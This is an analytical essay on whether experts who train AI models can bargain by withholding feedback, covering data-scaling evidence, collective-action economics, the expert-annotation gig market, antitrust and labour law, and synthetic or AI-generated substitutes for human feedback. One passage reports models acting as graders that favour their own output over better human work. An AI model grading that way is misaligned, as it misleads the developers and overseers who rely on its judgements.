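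A group with unusual tastes can thus damage one part of a service with little effect on the rest. This might help a competitor, such as a site for horror films. But strikers would mostly harm people like themselves, so some may refuse to join. Specialist doctors would be in a similar position, except that they would mostly harm their patients.

The results apply only partly to language models. When film fans strike, the recommender loses the information it needs to serve them, but a doctor who stops grading a chatbot's answers still gets the same answers as everyone else. Experts can therefore count only on the effect on non-strikers, which was small in the larger dataset. The simulated strikers also deleted all their past ratings, whereas developers usually keep experts' past work.

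Experts' main advantage over film fans is that they contribute to much smaller datasets, so a few of them can make up a large share of the contributors. How much this helps depends on how much feedback a model needs.

### How much expert feedback a model needs

Models turned out to need few demonstrations. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for InstructGPT, its retrained GPT-3 of 2022. A year later, in an experiment recounted in the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), Zhou and colleagues retrained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They called it LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") and argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, while demonstrations mainly teach it how to present an answer. If so, doctors who withheld demonstrations would weaken how a chatbot presents its answers more than what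 it knows about medicine.

Later work suggests that this is true of style but less so of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a model's style stops improving after about 100 examples, while its reasoning on a specific task keeps improving with more. In the paper's own experiments on a small model, demonstrations of the right format were enough for reinforcement learning to then improve the reasoning. This worked because a program could check the answers, which is rarely possible for medical advice.

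A similar threshold appears in robotics. In *ExpertGen* (2026), robots learned simple tasks such as opening a drawer about as well from 200 demonstrations as from 1,000, and did noticeably worse only with 50. A strike that cut the supply from 1,000 to 200 would have barely affected how well the robots learned these tasks.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) cites several studies in which small, carefully chosen sets of examples matched or outperformed large, poorly filtered ones. Losing a few careful contributors could therefore hurt a developer more than losing many careless ones.

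The returns on preference judgements diminish even faster than a power law would suggest. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the improvement in answers grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The height of the tallest person in a crowd grows with the size of the crowd in the same way. The tallest of a thousand people is usually only a few centimetres taller than the tallest of a hundred.

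If the improvement is exactly proportional to that square root, cutting the comparisons from 300,000 to 210,000 loses 1.4% of the improvement, and cutting them to 30,000 loses about 10%. These percentages are rough because the curves that Aouad and colleagues fitted also include a constant. A large reward model made the comparisons instead of people, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work. The pattern persisted when they added enough random noise to reverse a third of the judgements.

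Developers can also use fewer comparisons if they choose them well. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that matched the results of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. The chatbot writes sixteen answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks predict which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the person judges the pair on which the predictions differ most. When the task was to label a comment as positive or negative, the method chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", from which it would have learned nothing.

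A developer that lost 90% of its comparisons could thus make up the loss by switching to such a method, at least if it had previously used the simple baseline procedure. (Asghari and colleagues also used a model in place of human judges.) But strikers could exploit the method's need for feedback throughout training, even though it needs less in total. It selects pairs from answers that the current chatbot has just written and updates the chatbot after every 64 judgements, so a stockpile of old comparisons would be a poor replacement for new ones.

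More data doesn't always compensate for missing expertise. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that reward models became steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as their training data grew to 15 million preference pairs from public forums. The larger models also improved on questions with clear right answers. But the models did not become steadily better at predicting subjective preferences. Where doctors disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be with a frightened patient, millions of forum votes may not replace the doctors' judgements.

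Rubrics need the least data. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model work out why people preferred one answer to the other in 70 pairs, then condense the reasons into a rubric with five main dimensions. A small model that graded answers with this rubric made the correct choice on a standard test 80.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. The grader already scored about 75% without the rubric, so most of its ability came from earlier training. In a specialty that its earlier training covered poorly, 70 pairs would probably achieve less.

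Training on rubrics also takes few prompts. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on about 320 prompts with expert-checked criteria raised its average score from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers chose the best version of the model using the same prompts they tested it on, which somewhat inflates the gain.

Gunjal and colleagues found that training on medical rubrics worked less well when the models that drafted them had not seen expert reference answers. Including more than the essential criteria raised the score on a set of HealthBench questions from 34.9% to 37.2%. Leaving out the weights made little difference to the overall score, although an average over many questions could hide a change in how often the chatbot gives a particular warning.

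### Small pools of experts

Vincent draws on this kind of evidence in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* to argue that strikes by the general public have become harder, while specialties with few experts have become "niche bottlenecks". In Vincent's illustrative example, one person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% if ten people contribute, but by only a thousandth of a percentage point if ten million do. Vincent expects developers to turn to licensed and machine-made data, shifting leverage toward whatever data remains scarce.

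The same learning curve favors conscious data contribution over a strike when the group is small. In their 2021 framework, Vincent and colleagues note that giving data to a small competitor can help it a great deal even when withholding the data barely hurts a large company. If b = 0.3 and a developer has 100,000 expert judgements, withdrawing 1,000 of them raises its reducible error by 0.3%. Giving those 1,000 to a rival that has 1,000 of its own lowers the rival's reducible error by 19%.

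Many specialist datasets do come from small groups. According to Chen and colleagues, HealthBench's 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 criteria per physician. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for models, reports that the physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. That averages about ten physicians per specialty, the same number as in Vincent's example.

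Other groups are smaller still. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, relied on 39 legal experts. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 clinicians from ten specialties did all the expert work. Only seven wrote the criteria for individual questions, and two others settled disputes over them. But some groups are larger. *Xpertbench* (2026) used well over 200 experts for 1,346 tasks in several professions. Researchers built all these datasets for testing, though developers can use similar rubrics for training.

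If five of ten equally productive experts leave, half of the data goes with them, and the reducible error in their specialty rises by 23% when b is 0.3. Five people leaving a pool of 10,000 would raise it by 0.015%. Even a large loss in one specialty may not affect the developer much, because a 50% rise in that specialty's error would raise the average over 26 equally weighted specialties by only 2%. A company that sells a tool for that specialty alone would face the full 50% rise.

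A small pool is also cheap to replace if other people can do the work. *LexRubric* (2026) describes a legal dataset of 649 questions with 12,337 criteria. Three experts worked on each question, and each earned between $44.10 and $73.50 for it. Expert pay for the whole dataset therefore came to between about $86,000 and $143,000, which a large developer could afford to spend again. Finding the people need not take long either. The group behind *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a test of professional work, grew from 76 experts to 137 with the same vetting, which consisted of an interview of up to 45 minutes and a paid test of an hour or two.

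Vincent's argument therefore depends more on how many people could do the work than on how many the developer employs. If q people are qualified and the developer needs m of them, a refusal leaves it short only when at least q − m + 1 of the qualified people refuse. A developer that needs ten of 2,000 qualified cardiologists has enough unless 1,991 refuse. If it needs ten of the twelve people who understand a rare disease, three refusals are enough to leave it short. HealthBench used ten physicians per specialty, but in most specialties thousands of others could have written the criteria.

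Some contributors are harder to replace than others, but this does not always help them steer training. The *PLawBench* researchers picked 17 of their 39 experts as senior annotators, who led the checking of everyone's work. They chose the people whose work best matched the researchers' own requirements and way of reasoning, so experts who wanted different criteria would have been less likely to be chosen.

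The same formula shows why efficient training methods are bad for strikers. If a new method lets the developer train with two of the twelve rare-disease specialists instead of ten, each specialist's feedback contributes more to the model, but eleven of the twelve must refuse to leave the developer with too few. If one specialist can judge all 70 pairs needed for a rubric, the refusal fails unless all twelve take part.

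## Free riders, paid replacements and competition law

Getting nearly everyone in a specialty to withhold feedback is hard, even when all of them would gain from it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins something that benefits every member, such as a higher fee, the members who did nothing to win it benefit too, so each would rather leave the effort to the others.

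Suppose a hundred doctors grade a chatbot's answers for $150 an hour, 20 hours a week, and could earn $50 an hour elsewhere. They plan to refuse for four weeks, which would cost each of them $8,000. If at least 80 take part, the developer will raise the fee to $200 for everyone over the following 40 weeks, which is worth $40,000 to each doctor. Compared with carrying on at $150, one doctor can expect these gains and losses:

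| | 80 or more colleagues refuse | 78 or fewer colleagues refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | +$32,000 | −$8,000 |
| She accepts the work | +$40,000 | $0 |

In both columns she is $8,000 better off accepting. She gains from refusing only if exactly 79 colleagues refuse, because her decision then determines the outcome. Refusing has the higher expected payoff if she thinks the chance of that is above 20%. If each colleague is 80% likely to refuse, the chance is only about 10%, so she keeps working. Her colleagues reason the same way and the fee stays at $150, although each would have gained $32,000 if all had refused.

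### What holds a refusal together

Olson thought that small groups could avoid this problem. If eight of ten doctors must refuse, the chance that exactly seven of the other nine do so is about 30%, and refusing becomes the better choice. But the group has to include most of the people who could do the work, whether or not the developer already uses them. Specialists in a rare disease may be few enough to sustain a refusal, but there are too many cardiologists.

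Olson argued that larger groups need to offer members something outsiders can't have. One of his examples was the American Medical Association, which gave its members medical journals and help with malpractice suits. Doctors joined for these benefits, and their dues paid for lobbying that helped every doctor. An association of AI trainers could similarly offer insurance or legal help with unpaid invoices.

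A profession can also punish free riders. In the 1930s the American Medical Association and its Washington affiliate took action against doctors who worked for a prepaid health plan, and pressed hospitals to exclude them. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the associations' convictions under the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors from agreeing to restrain trade.

A conditional pledge addresses a different worry, refusing alone. If the doctors promise to refuse only once 80 have signed, nobody risks the $8,000 loss. But a doctor who expects 80 others to sign will still be tempted not to. Raising the threshold to 100 makes every signature necessary, but it also lets a single doctor block the plan.

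The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver thought Olson had made failure look too certain. In *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), they argued that much depends on how the result grows with the number of contributors. Sometimes the first contributions have the most effect. Once two residents have reported a pothole, a third call adds little, so most people free ride and the city fills the hole anyway. In other cases, early contributions have almost no effect by themselves but make later ones more worthwhile. Such efforts usually fail unless a few people with unusual commitment or resources, the critical mass, make the early contributions.

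A strike over expert feedback is one of these harder cases, because a model's performance drops little until most of its data is gone. The first doctors to refuse give up their income for little effect, so they have to believe many more will follow.

Marwell and Oliver also disputed the idea that large groups are always at a disadvantage. If winning takes the same effort and money however many people benefit, a large group is more likely to contain enough committed people to provide it. Organizers have to find those people first, which is easier when members have social ties. Among experts, the obvious candidates are practising specialists with a salary, who lose little by turning down a side job that a laid-off screenwriter may need to pay rent.

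### The market for expert feedback

AI developers buy much of their expert feedback through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that these companies pitch themselves as something like Uber for people who train AI.

The fullest account of the work is *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026), for which the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for The Verge and New York Magazine. According to the article, Mercor began in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with technology companies, but changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals. About 30,000 professionals now work on its platform each week, for clients that have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale AI claims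 to have signed up more than 700,000 people with degrees.

An applicant to Mercor talks on camera to an AI interviewer. Those who get an offer sign a contract, go through a background check and install software that monitors their computer. They then join a Slack channel where hundreds of others may be writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Some projects accept only "stumpers", tasks that the client's current model fails. On others, teams of lawyers or consultants spend days producing the emails, slides and forecasts of an imaginary company, which another team uses to test a model.

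Pay varies widely. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives a range of $20 to $185 an hour for contract work at Mercor and up to $1,000 an hour at Surge AI for startup chief executives and venture capital partners. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. The same month, bianet's *Humans in the machine* reported that credentialed professionals were earning as much as $150 an hour, and sometimes more.

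Few people can be earning such rates full time. Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, or an average of roughly $350 a week for each of its 30,000 weekly workers. At $150 an hour, that would be less than two and a half hours' work. A professional with a good job elsewhere could give that up without hardship, which should help organizers.

Many of the people Dzieza interviewed had no good job elsewhere. One, a graphic designer in her fifties, had lost 85% of her work within a year. A television producer had lost a recurring job to ChatGPT and had no other source of income. The wider job market was also poor. On Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, postings fell by more than 16% in a year while applications per posting rose by 26%. These workers had often lost work to AI and disliked training it, but took the job because they needed the money.

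A strike is also difficult to time because the work is intermittent. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from an intermediary, which hires chemists. After they produce a batch, the project pauses while the developer tests how the data affects its model. The project may then resume with different instructions, move to a competing intermediary or end. Contractors seldom know which will happen, so they can't choose the week when a refusal would hurt most. A developer might also mistake a short strike for a routine pause.

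Experts may also have only a limited time to act. A linguist told Dzieza that late in 2025 the models became much harder to stump, and that his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. Everyone else had the same experience, and the project soon ended. Five months later he was still out of work. He would have had far more bargaining power in his first month on the project than at the end.

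Intermediaries keep far more people available than they need, because contractors cost nothing while idle and an AI interviewer can screen any number of applicants. When new tasks appear in Slack, people stop what they are doing to claim them before others can. An employer facing an ordinary strike has to find replacements, but these intermediaries already have people who have passed the interview and are waiting for work.

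Secrecy keeps these people apart. Mercor's managers refer to the customer only as "the client", and a worker who learns its identity may not tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project. Some workers are so afraid of breaking the rules that they invent codenames for the official codenames, such as "Poe" for a project called "Raven". Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence works as the developers' "pricing power", because workers can't ask for what their work is worth if they can't prove what they have done. The secrecy also leaves organizers without their simplest tool, a list of the workers.

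### A boycott that did not happen

In November 2025 Mercor cut the pay of thousands of people at once, which gave them a very clear common grievance. About 5,000 of them were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, on a project called Musen that they expected to last until the end of the year. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) dates the announcement that Musen was ending to November 11. Mercor then invited them to a new project, Nova, which paid $16 an hour.

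Contractors told reporters that the work was essentially the same. In *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, Wilkins quotes one who accepted, who said the workers had wanted to boycott the new project but could not afford to lose the income. This is Olson's free-rider problem, made worse by poverty. Someone with no other income would have lost $16 for every hour they refused to work, in order to restore an old rate that was $5 an hour higher. They would have needed more than three weeks at the old rate to make up for each week of boycott, on a project that Mercor could end without notice.

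The workers would also have struggled to coordinate. In the new Slack workspace, Mercor removed all but two channels and disabled direct messages between workers. Its representatives deleted complaints from the Reddit forum they ran, so workers set up two forums of their own. When a request for help accidentally reached more than a thousand people by email, recipients began replying to everyone. This was probably the closest the workers came to a mass meeting.

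The Musen workers were easy to replace because tagging videos takes little training. Specialists have more individual bargaining power, and a civil rights attorney can get $400 an hour without a union. But conditions can get worse for better-qualified workers too. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that pay fell and targets rose as projects went on. One woman who wrote rubrics returned to almost the same job at $8 an hour less, with harder tasks and no more time to do them.

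### What data workers' organizations have won

Lower-paid workers have organized the most. In the United States, raters who judge Google's search results and AI answers have campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for that time. About half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% to replace their own.

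By the union's account, the campaign's main success came in January 2023, when thousands of Google raters who had earned as little as $10 an hour got a raise to at least $14. They worked for a contractor owned by Appen, and Google ended its agreement with Appen the following year. Organizing among more qualified raters has been less successful. GlobalLogic, another contractor, hired teachers, writers and people with advanced degrees to improve Google's chatbot Gemini. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions, and that some had filed complaints with the federal labor board.

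Data labelers in Kenya, who often earn a few dollars a day, have formed a Data Labelers Association. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to label pornography by day and impersonate sex chatbots in a second job. In March 2026 the association was still recruiting members and campaigning for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict confidentiality agreements. According to Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, the African Content Moderators Union formed in 2023 in response to conditions at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi.

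Kenyan courts may have given such groups more than employers have. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* on a ruling that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. Freelancers who label data online might find the ruling harder to use because they have no obvious workplace.

Data Workers United, an international network, held its first meeting online in late November 2026, with more than a hundred participants. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, on the German site netzpolitik.org, that participants asked how to organize where no community exists yet and confidentiality clauses forbid them to discuss their work. A colleague from Venezuela advised them to start by talking to others and gathering information. The network plans to offer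 training and support in labor disputes and to hold a world congress in 2027. It relies on a philanthropic funder for now, so it does not yet have the dues or strike fund that would help members keep withholding their work.

These groups want higher pay, paid waiting time, health care and the freedom to talk. None has focused its demands on what a model learns. People who don't know which model they are training have little basis for demanding changes to it.

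### When refusing together is illegal

American employees have had a legal right to strike, with or without a union, since the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. In 1947 Congress excluded independent contractors from the Act. Mercor treats its professionals as contractors, so the company can drop them without violating the Act if they strike. The strikers may also violate antitrust law, which treats independent professionals as competing businesses.

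About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., learned this after a successful strike. They made their living defending poor people accused of crimes, for fees of $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, which had not changed since 1970. In September 1983, about 90% of them stopped taking new cases. Within ten days, officials feared that the city's criminal courts would collapse, and within about two weeks the city agreed to pay $35 an hour. By Olson's reasoning, the group was well placed to act together, because it was small, its members met regularly at the courthouse, and few other lawyers wanted the work.

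The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged the lawyers with fixing prices, and the Supreme Court agreed in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). The justices were willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that better pay would improve legal defence, but the Court held that competitors who jointly refuse to sell until the buyer pays more are still fixing a price. The majority also held that the FTC didn't have to prove that the lawyers had power over the market. Justice William Brennan dissented on that point, arguing that a boycott can also be political expression.

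The lawyers' penalty was an order not to do it again. Others could face worse, since private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can claim three times their losses. Professionals can legally turn down work for their own reasons, even if many do so at once. The offence is agreeing with each other to refuse it, and a public pledge with a hundred signatures is strong evidence of such an agreement.

The lawyers had argued that the Constitution protected their boycott. They relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a case that began when Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants in 1966. Their demands included desegregated public facilities and Black police officers. The merchants sued and won more than a million dollars in a state court, but the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected the boycott's nonviolent parts. In the lawyers' case, the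 Court distinguished the two boycotts on the ground that the residents had sought equal rights, while the lawyers wanted higher fees for themselves.

This distinction might give more protection to experts who want to change a model than to those who want a raise. Doctors who asked for no money and refused to grade answers until a developer gave the bleeding warning more weight could argue that they were closer to the residents of Port Gibson. A court could reject that argument because the residents were customers who wanted the government to respect their constitutional rights, while the doctors would be sellers with a complaint about a private company's product.

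*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is a discouraging precedent for such doctors. Dental insurers wanted X-rays with each claim to check whether treatment was necessary. Fewer than a hundred dentists, who called themselves a union in the hope of avoiding antitrust law, agreed not to send any. They said they were protecting patients from insurers who would deny care based on X-rays alone. The Supreme Court weighed the boycott's effects, rather than condemning it outright as it later condemned the lawyers' boycott, and ruled unanimously against the dentists. It would not let them decide for their customers that less information was better. Experts who withhold feedback on safety grounds would have to explain why their case is different.

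One way to avoid antitrust liability is the labor exemption. In the Clayton Act of 1914, Congress declared that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and in 1932 it barred federal courts from stopping most labor disputes, even when the parties are not employer and employee. Courts have long disagreed about how far these protections extend to contractors. In 1942, for instance, the Supreme Court denied protection to fishermen because they were selling fish, not their labor.

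The most important recent decision concerns jockeys in Puerto Rico, independent contractors who refused to race for three days in 2016 in a dispute over pay. A trial court ordered them and their association to pay more than a million dollars in damages. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in 2022. It held that the exemption depends on whether people are seeking better pay for their labor, and that contractors can qualify. Experts who grade answers by the hour look more like the jockeys than the fishermen, but the reverse is true of experts who license a finished dataset.

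That decision binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states. In January 2025 the FTC voted three to two to adopt a policy statement that took the same view, but Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, became the agency's chairman less than a week later. Such a statement also doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. American contractors who strike for higher fees therefore have a better defence than the Washington lawyers had in 1983, but they can't be sure courts in their part of the country will accept it.

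States can offer firmer protection, because antitrust law exempts arrangements that a state authorizes and supervises. A California law that took effect in January 2026 lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively while remaining contractors. Massachusetts voters approved a similar scheme in 2024, but neither covers people who train AI.

Contractors could also seek to be classified as employees. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, claiming that it controlled their work so closely that it should treat them as employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits. Winning would bring workers closer to a protected right to strike over pay, though federal labor law applies its own test of who is an employee. It would help less with the content of training, because American employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions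 but generally not over product design. A rubric is partly a work instruction and partly product design, and developers would have good reason to call it product design.

### Europe's exemption for solo workers

The European Union has gone further. Its competition law also treats self-employed people as businesses, but the European Commission issued guidelines in September 2022 that exempt many collective agreements by the "solo self-employed", people without employees who rely mainly on their own labor. The exemption applies to those who earn at least half their income from one client, work side by side with the client's employees, or work through a digital labor platform. The Commission has also promised not to act against collective agreements between other solo self-employed people and a client that has ten or more staff or annual turnover above €2 million, which includes every large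 AI developer.

A doctor in Lyon who grades answers through a platform could therefore join others in negotiating a fee with much less risk than a doctor in Chicago. But the Commission's promise doesn't bind courts, and the guidelines cover only agreements about working conditions, which clearly include pay and less clearly include the contents of a rubric. The guidelines also exclude people who merely exploit assets they own, so photographers who license an existing archive may not be covered.

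A separate EU directive on platform work addresses the isolation of people like Mercor's contractors. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. If a platform directs and controls the work, its contractors can claim a legal presumption that they are employees, which the platform must then disprove. Platforms must also let workers contact one another privately and securely. Under such a rule, Mercor could not simply have removed direct messages when it cut pay.

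### Collective bargaining over information

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose giving producers of information a general right to bargain together. They start from an old problem in economics, which is that information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright, secrecy, public funding and the difficulty of extracting what is useful from a mass of documents have kept information worth producing. AI removes much of that difficulty. If nothing replaces these protections, they expect most of the value of information to go to the few companies with enough capital to exploit it.

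They propose that writers, researchers and other producers pool their rights through organizations they trust, which would negotiate with AI companies for them. Governments would create "safe harbors", rules that clearly exempt such joint ventures from antitrust liability. Researchers would supply methods for estimating how much particular data improves a model, so that both sides know what they are bargaining over. The negotiations would cover money, reporting and limits on what companies may do with the data. Those limits would allow a group to bargain over the direction of AI as well as payment.

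Vincent and colleagues consider two alternatives and find both insufficient. Governments could regulate AI directly, but developers have the political influence to weaken the rules, and no regulator covers every country. Open models, which anyone can download, could spread power more widely, but the best closed models may stay ahead, and running any large model takes capital. They also argue that developers would benefit from bargaining, because people supply better information when they have a stake in the result. The Firestone tires made during and just after the company's labor dispute are some evidence for this.

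In a similar proposal, the economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that people who sell their expertise to AI companies may need "unionlike organizations" with some form of collective ownership. Otherwise companies can play sellers off against one another, as each rushes to sell before someone else undercuts them.

The theory fits published work better than expert feedback. An article that anyone can copy may well sell for almost nothing, but a lawyer who grades answers on request is selling her time, for which someone is offering $400 an hour. If she writes a rubric, though, the developer can keep reusing it, so a bargaining organization might do better to ask for a payment each time the developer trains a model with it than for a higher hourly rate.

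Competition lawyers can object that an organization that sets the price of information for a whole profession is a cartel. Developers would pass on some of the cost to customers. The largest developers could afford the fees most easily, so the scheme might strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. Vincent and colleagues suggest that small developers buy only the information their business needs and build relationships with particular organizations. That could work for a company with one medical product, but less well for a new competitor that wants to build a general chatbot.

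Legal permission also doesn't solve Olson's problem. Glenn Danas, a lawyer at a firm that is suing Mercor, told Dzieza that data workers are in some ways easier to replace than Uber drivers, who have to be in the city where they work. If data workers in one place won better terms, companies could recruit elsewhere. Licensed professionals have some protection from this, since a developer that needs advice on California law can't get it from just anyone. For most other work, a bargaining organization would have to operate across borders, which competition law mostly doesn't do.

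A legal right to bargain doesn't oblige the other side to keep buying. In 2023 Canada passed a law requiring the largest internet platforms to negotiate payments with news publishers. Google, whose search engine would be much less useful without news, agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Meta decided that Facebook and Instagram could do without news, and Canadians have been unable to see or share it there since August 2023.

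## Synthetic data, AI graders and automatic checking as substitutes

When experts refuse to work, a developer can hire other experts or try to get the same feedback from a machine. A machine substitute caps what the developer will pay, as cheaper graders do in the bargaining formula, and it remains available even if everyone in the profession refuses. All of these substitutes still need some human work, so the experts' remaining leverage depends on what that work is and whether the developer already has it.

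### Demonstrations that models write

The cheapest replacement for a doctor's example answers is answers written by a language model. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 175 tasks written by people as patterns, and had it invent and answer about 52,000 more. Training GPT-3 on the results made it much better at following instructions. But when the researchers inspected 200 of the new tasks, only a little over half were sound in every respect. Training a model on its own output this way can improve the form of its answers, but can't add medical knowledge that it lacks.

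A weaker model can learn more by imitating a stronger one, which engineers call distillation, than by trial and error. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them from their much larger model R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when the same starting model learned by trial and error.

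Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, helps developers who are behind. The developer with the best medical model has no better one to imitate, so it still needs another source of training data. If doctors reached an agreement with that developer and refused to work for its rivals, the rivals could get some of the benefit of the doctors' work by training on the leading model's outputs.

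Even the leading developer may not need doctors to write answers. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues asked physicians to improve a chatbot's answers. The physicians improved on answers from models of September 2024, but not on answers from models of April 2025. Doctors don't normally write long replies to strangers, and the scoring may have missed some of what they added. Still, if doctors' edits no longer raise the score, withholding them does the developer little harm. The scoring did, however, rely on rubrics written by other physicians.

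### Model collapse

Training models on model-written text is known to risk degrading them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset for training the next model, and repeated the process over several generations. The models lost rare content first, and later their output no longer resembled the original text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

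Rare facts disappear partly by chance. Suppose one medical note in a thousand mentions a particular drug reaction, and a model has learned that frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 notes, the chance that none of them mentions the reaction is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those notes learns nothing about the reaction and can't pass it on. Common facts survive, but patients often consult specialists about the rare ones.

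Model collapse seems to give experts leverage, because developers would have to keep coming back to people for fresh data. But it mainly threatens developers who throw the human data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, their models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out the difference for a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* If each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, and the first model's error is e, then the error after n generations is

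n · e

If each generation trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far, the error is at most

e · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65e. After ten generations, replacing the data has multiplied the error by ten, while adding to it has raised the error by less than two thirds. Each new synthetic batch is a smaller part of a growing pile, so its mistakes count for less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained language and image models.

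Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In practice, though, mixing synthetic and ordinary data seems to work well. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models and found that those trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text could reach a given level of performance five to ten times faster than those trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on ordinary text.

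If experts withhold only future work, the developer keeps its old human data and can add synthetic data to it, which avoids the worst of model collapse. But synthetic data can't supply information that didn't exist when the experts stopped, such as the side effects of a drug approved a year later.

### AI feedback and its written principles

Developers began replacing human preference judgements with a model's in 2022. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A model answered provocative questions, criticized its answers against one of the principles and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. The model then compared pairs of answers under the same principles, and the researchers used its choices to train a reward model. People still judged helpfulness but did not label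 answers for harmlessness.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback. For summarization, people compared each model's summaries with those of a baseline trained only to imitate human-written ones. They preferred the AI-feedback model to the baseline 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model 73% of the time. In a test of harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model. The researchers estimated that AI judgements cost about a tenth as much as human ones.

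Professional work is harder to judge than summaries of online posts. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare models' work with that of human experts. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (71%). OpenAI still did not consider the grader reliable enough to replace them.

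An AI grader may also share the faults of the model it grades. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A developer that used such a model as its only judge would train the next model to repeat the judge's weaknesses.

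In constitutional training, someone must still write the principles. This takes little labor but strongly influences the direction of training. Anthropic's own researchers did it. Outside experts who refused to label answers would have no say in the principles unless the developer wanted their help writing them.

### Rubrics that a model applies

A rubric splits grading into smaller questions, which models answer more reliably. Arora and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decide whether answers met individual criteria and compared its decisions with physicians'. On five of seven themes, it matched the physicians' consensus better than the average physician did. Gunjal and colleagues found that models can also draft usable rubrics from reference answers.

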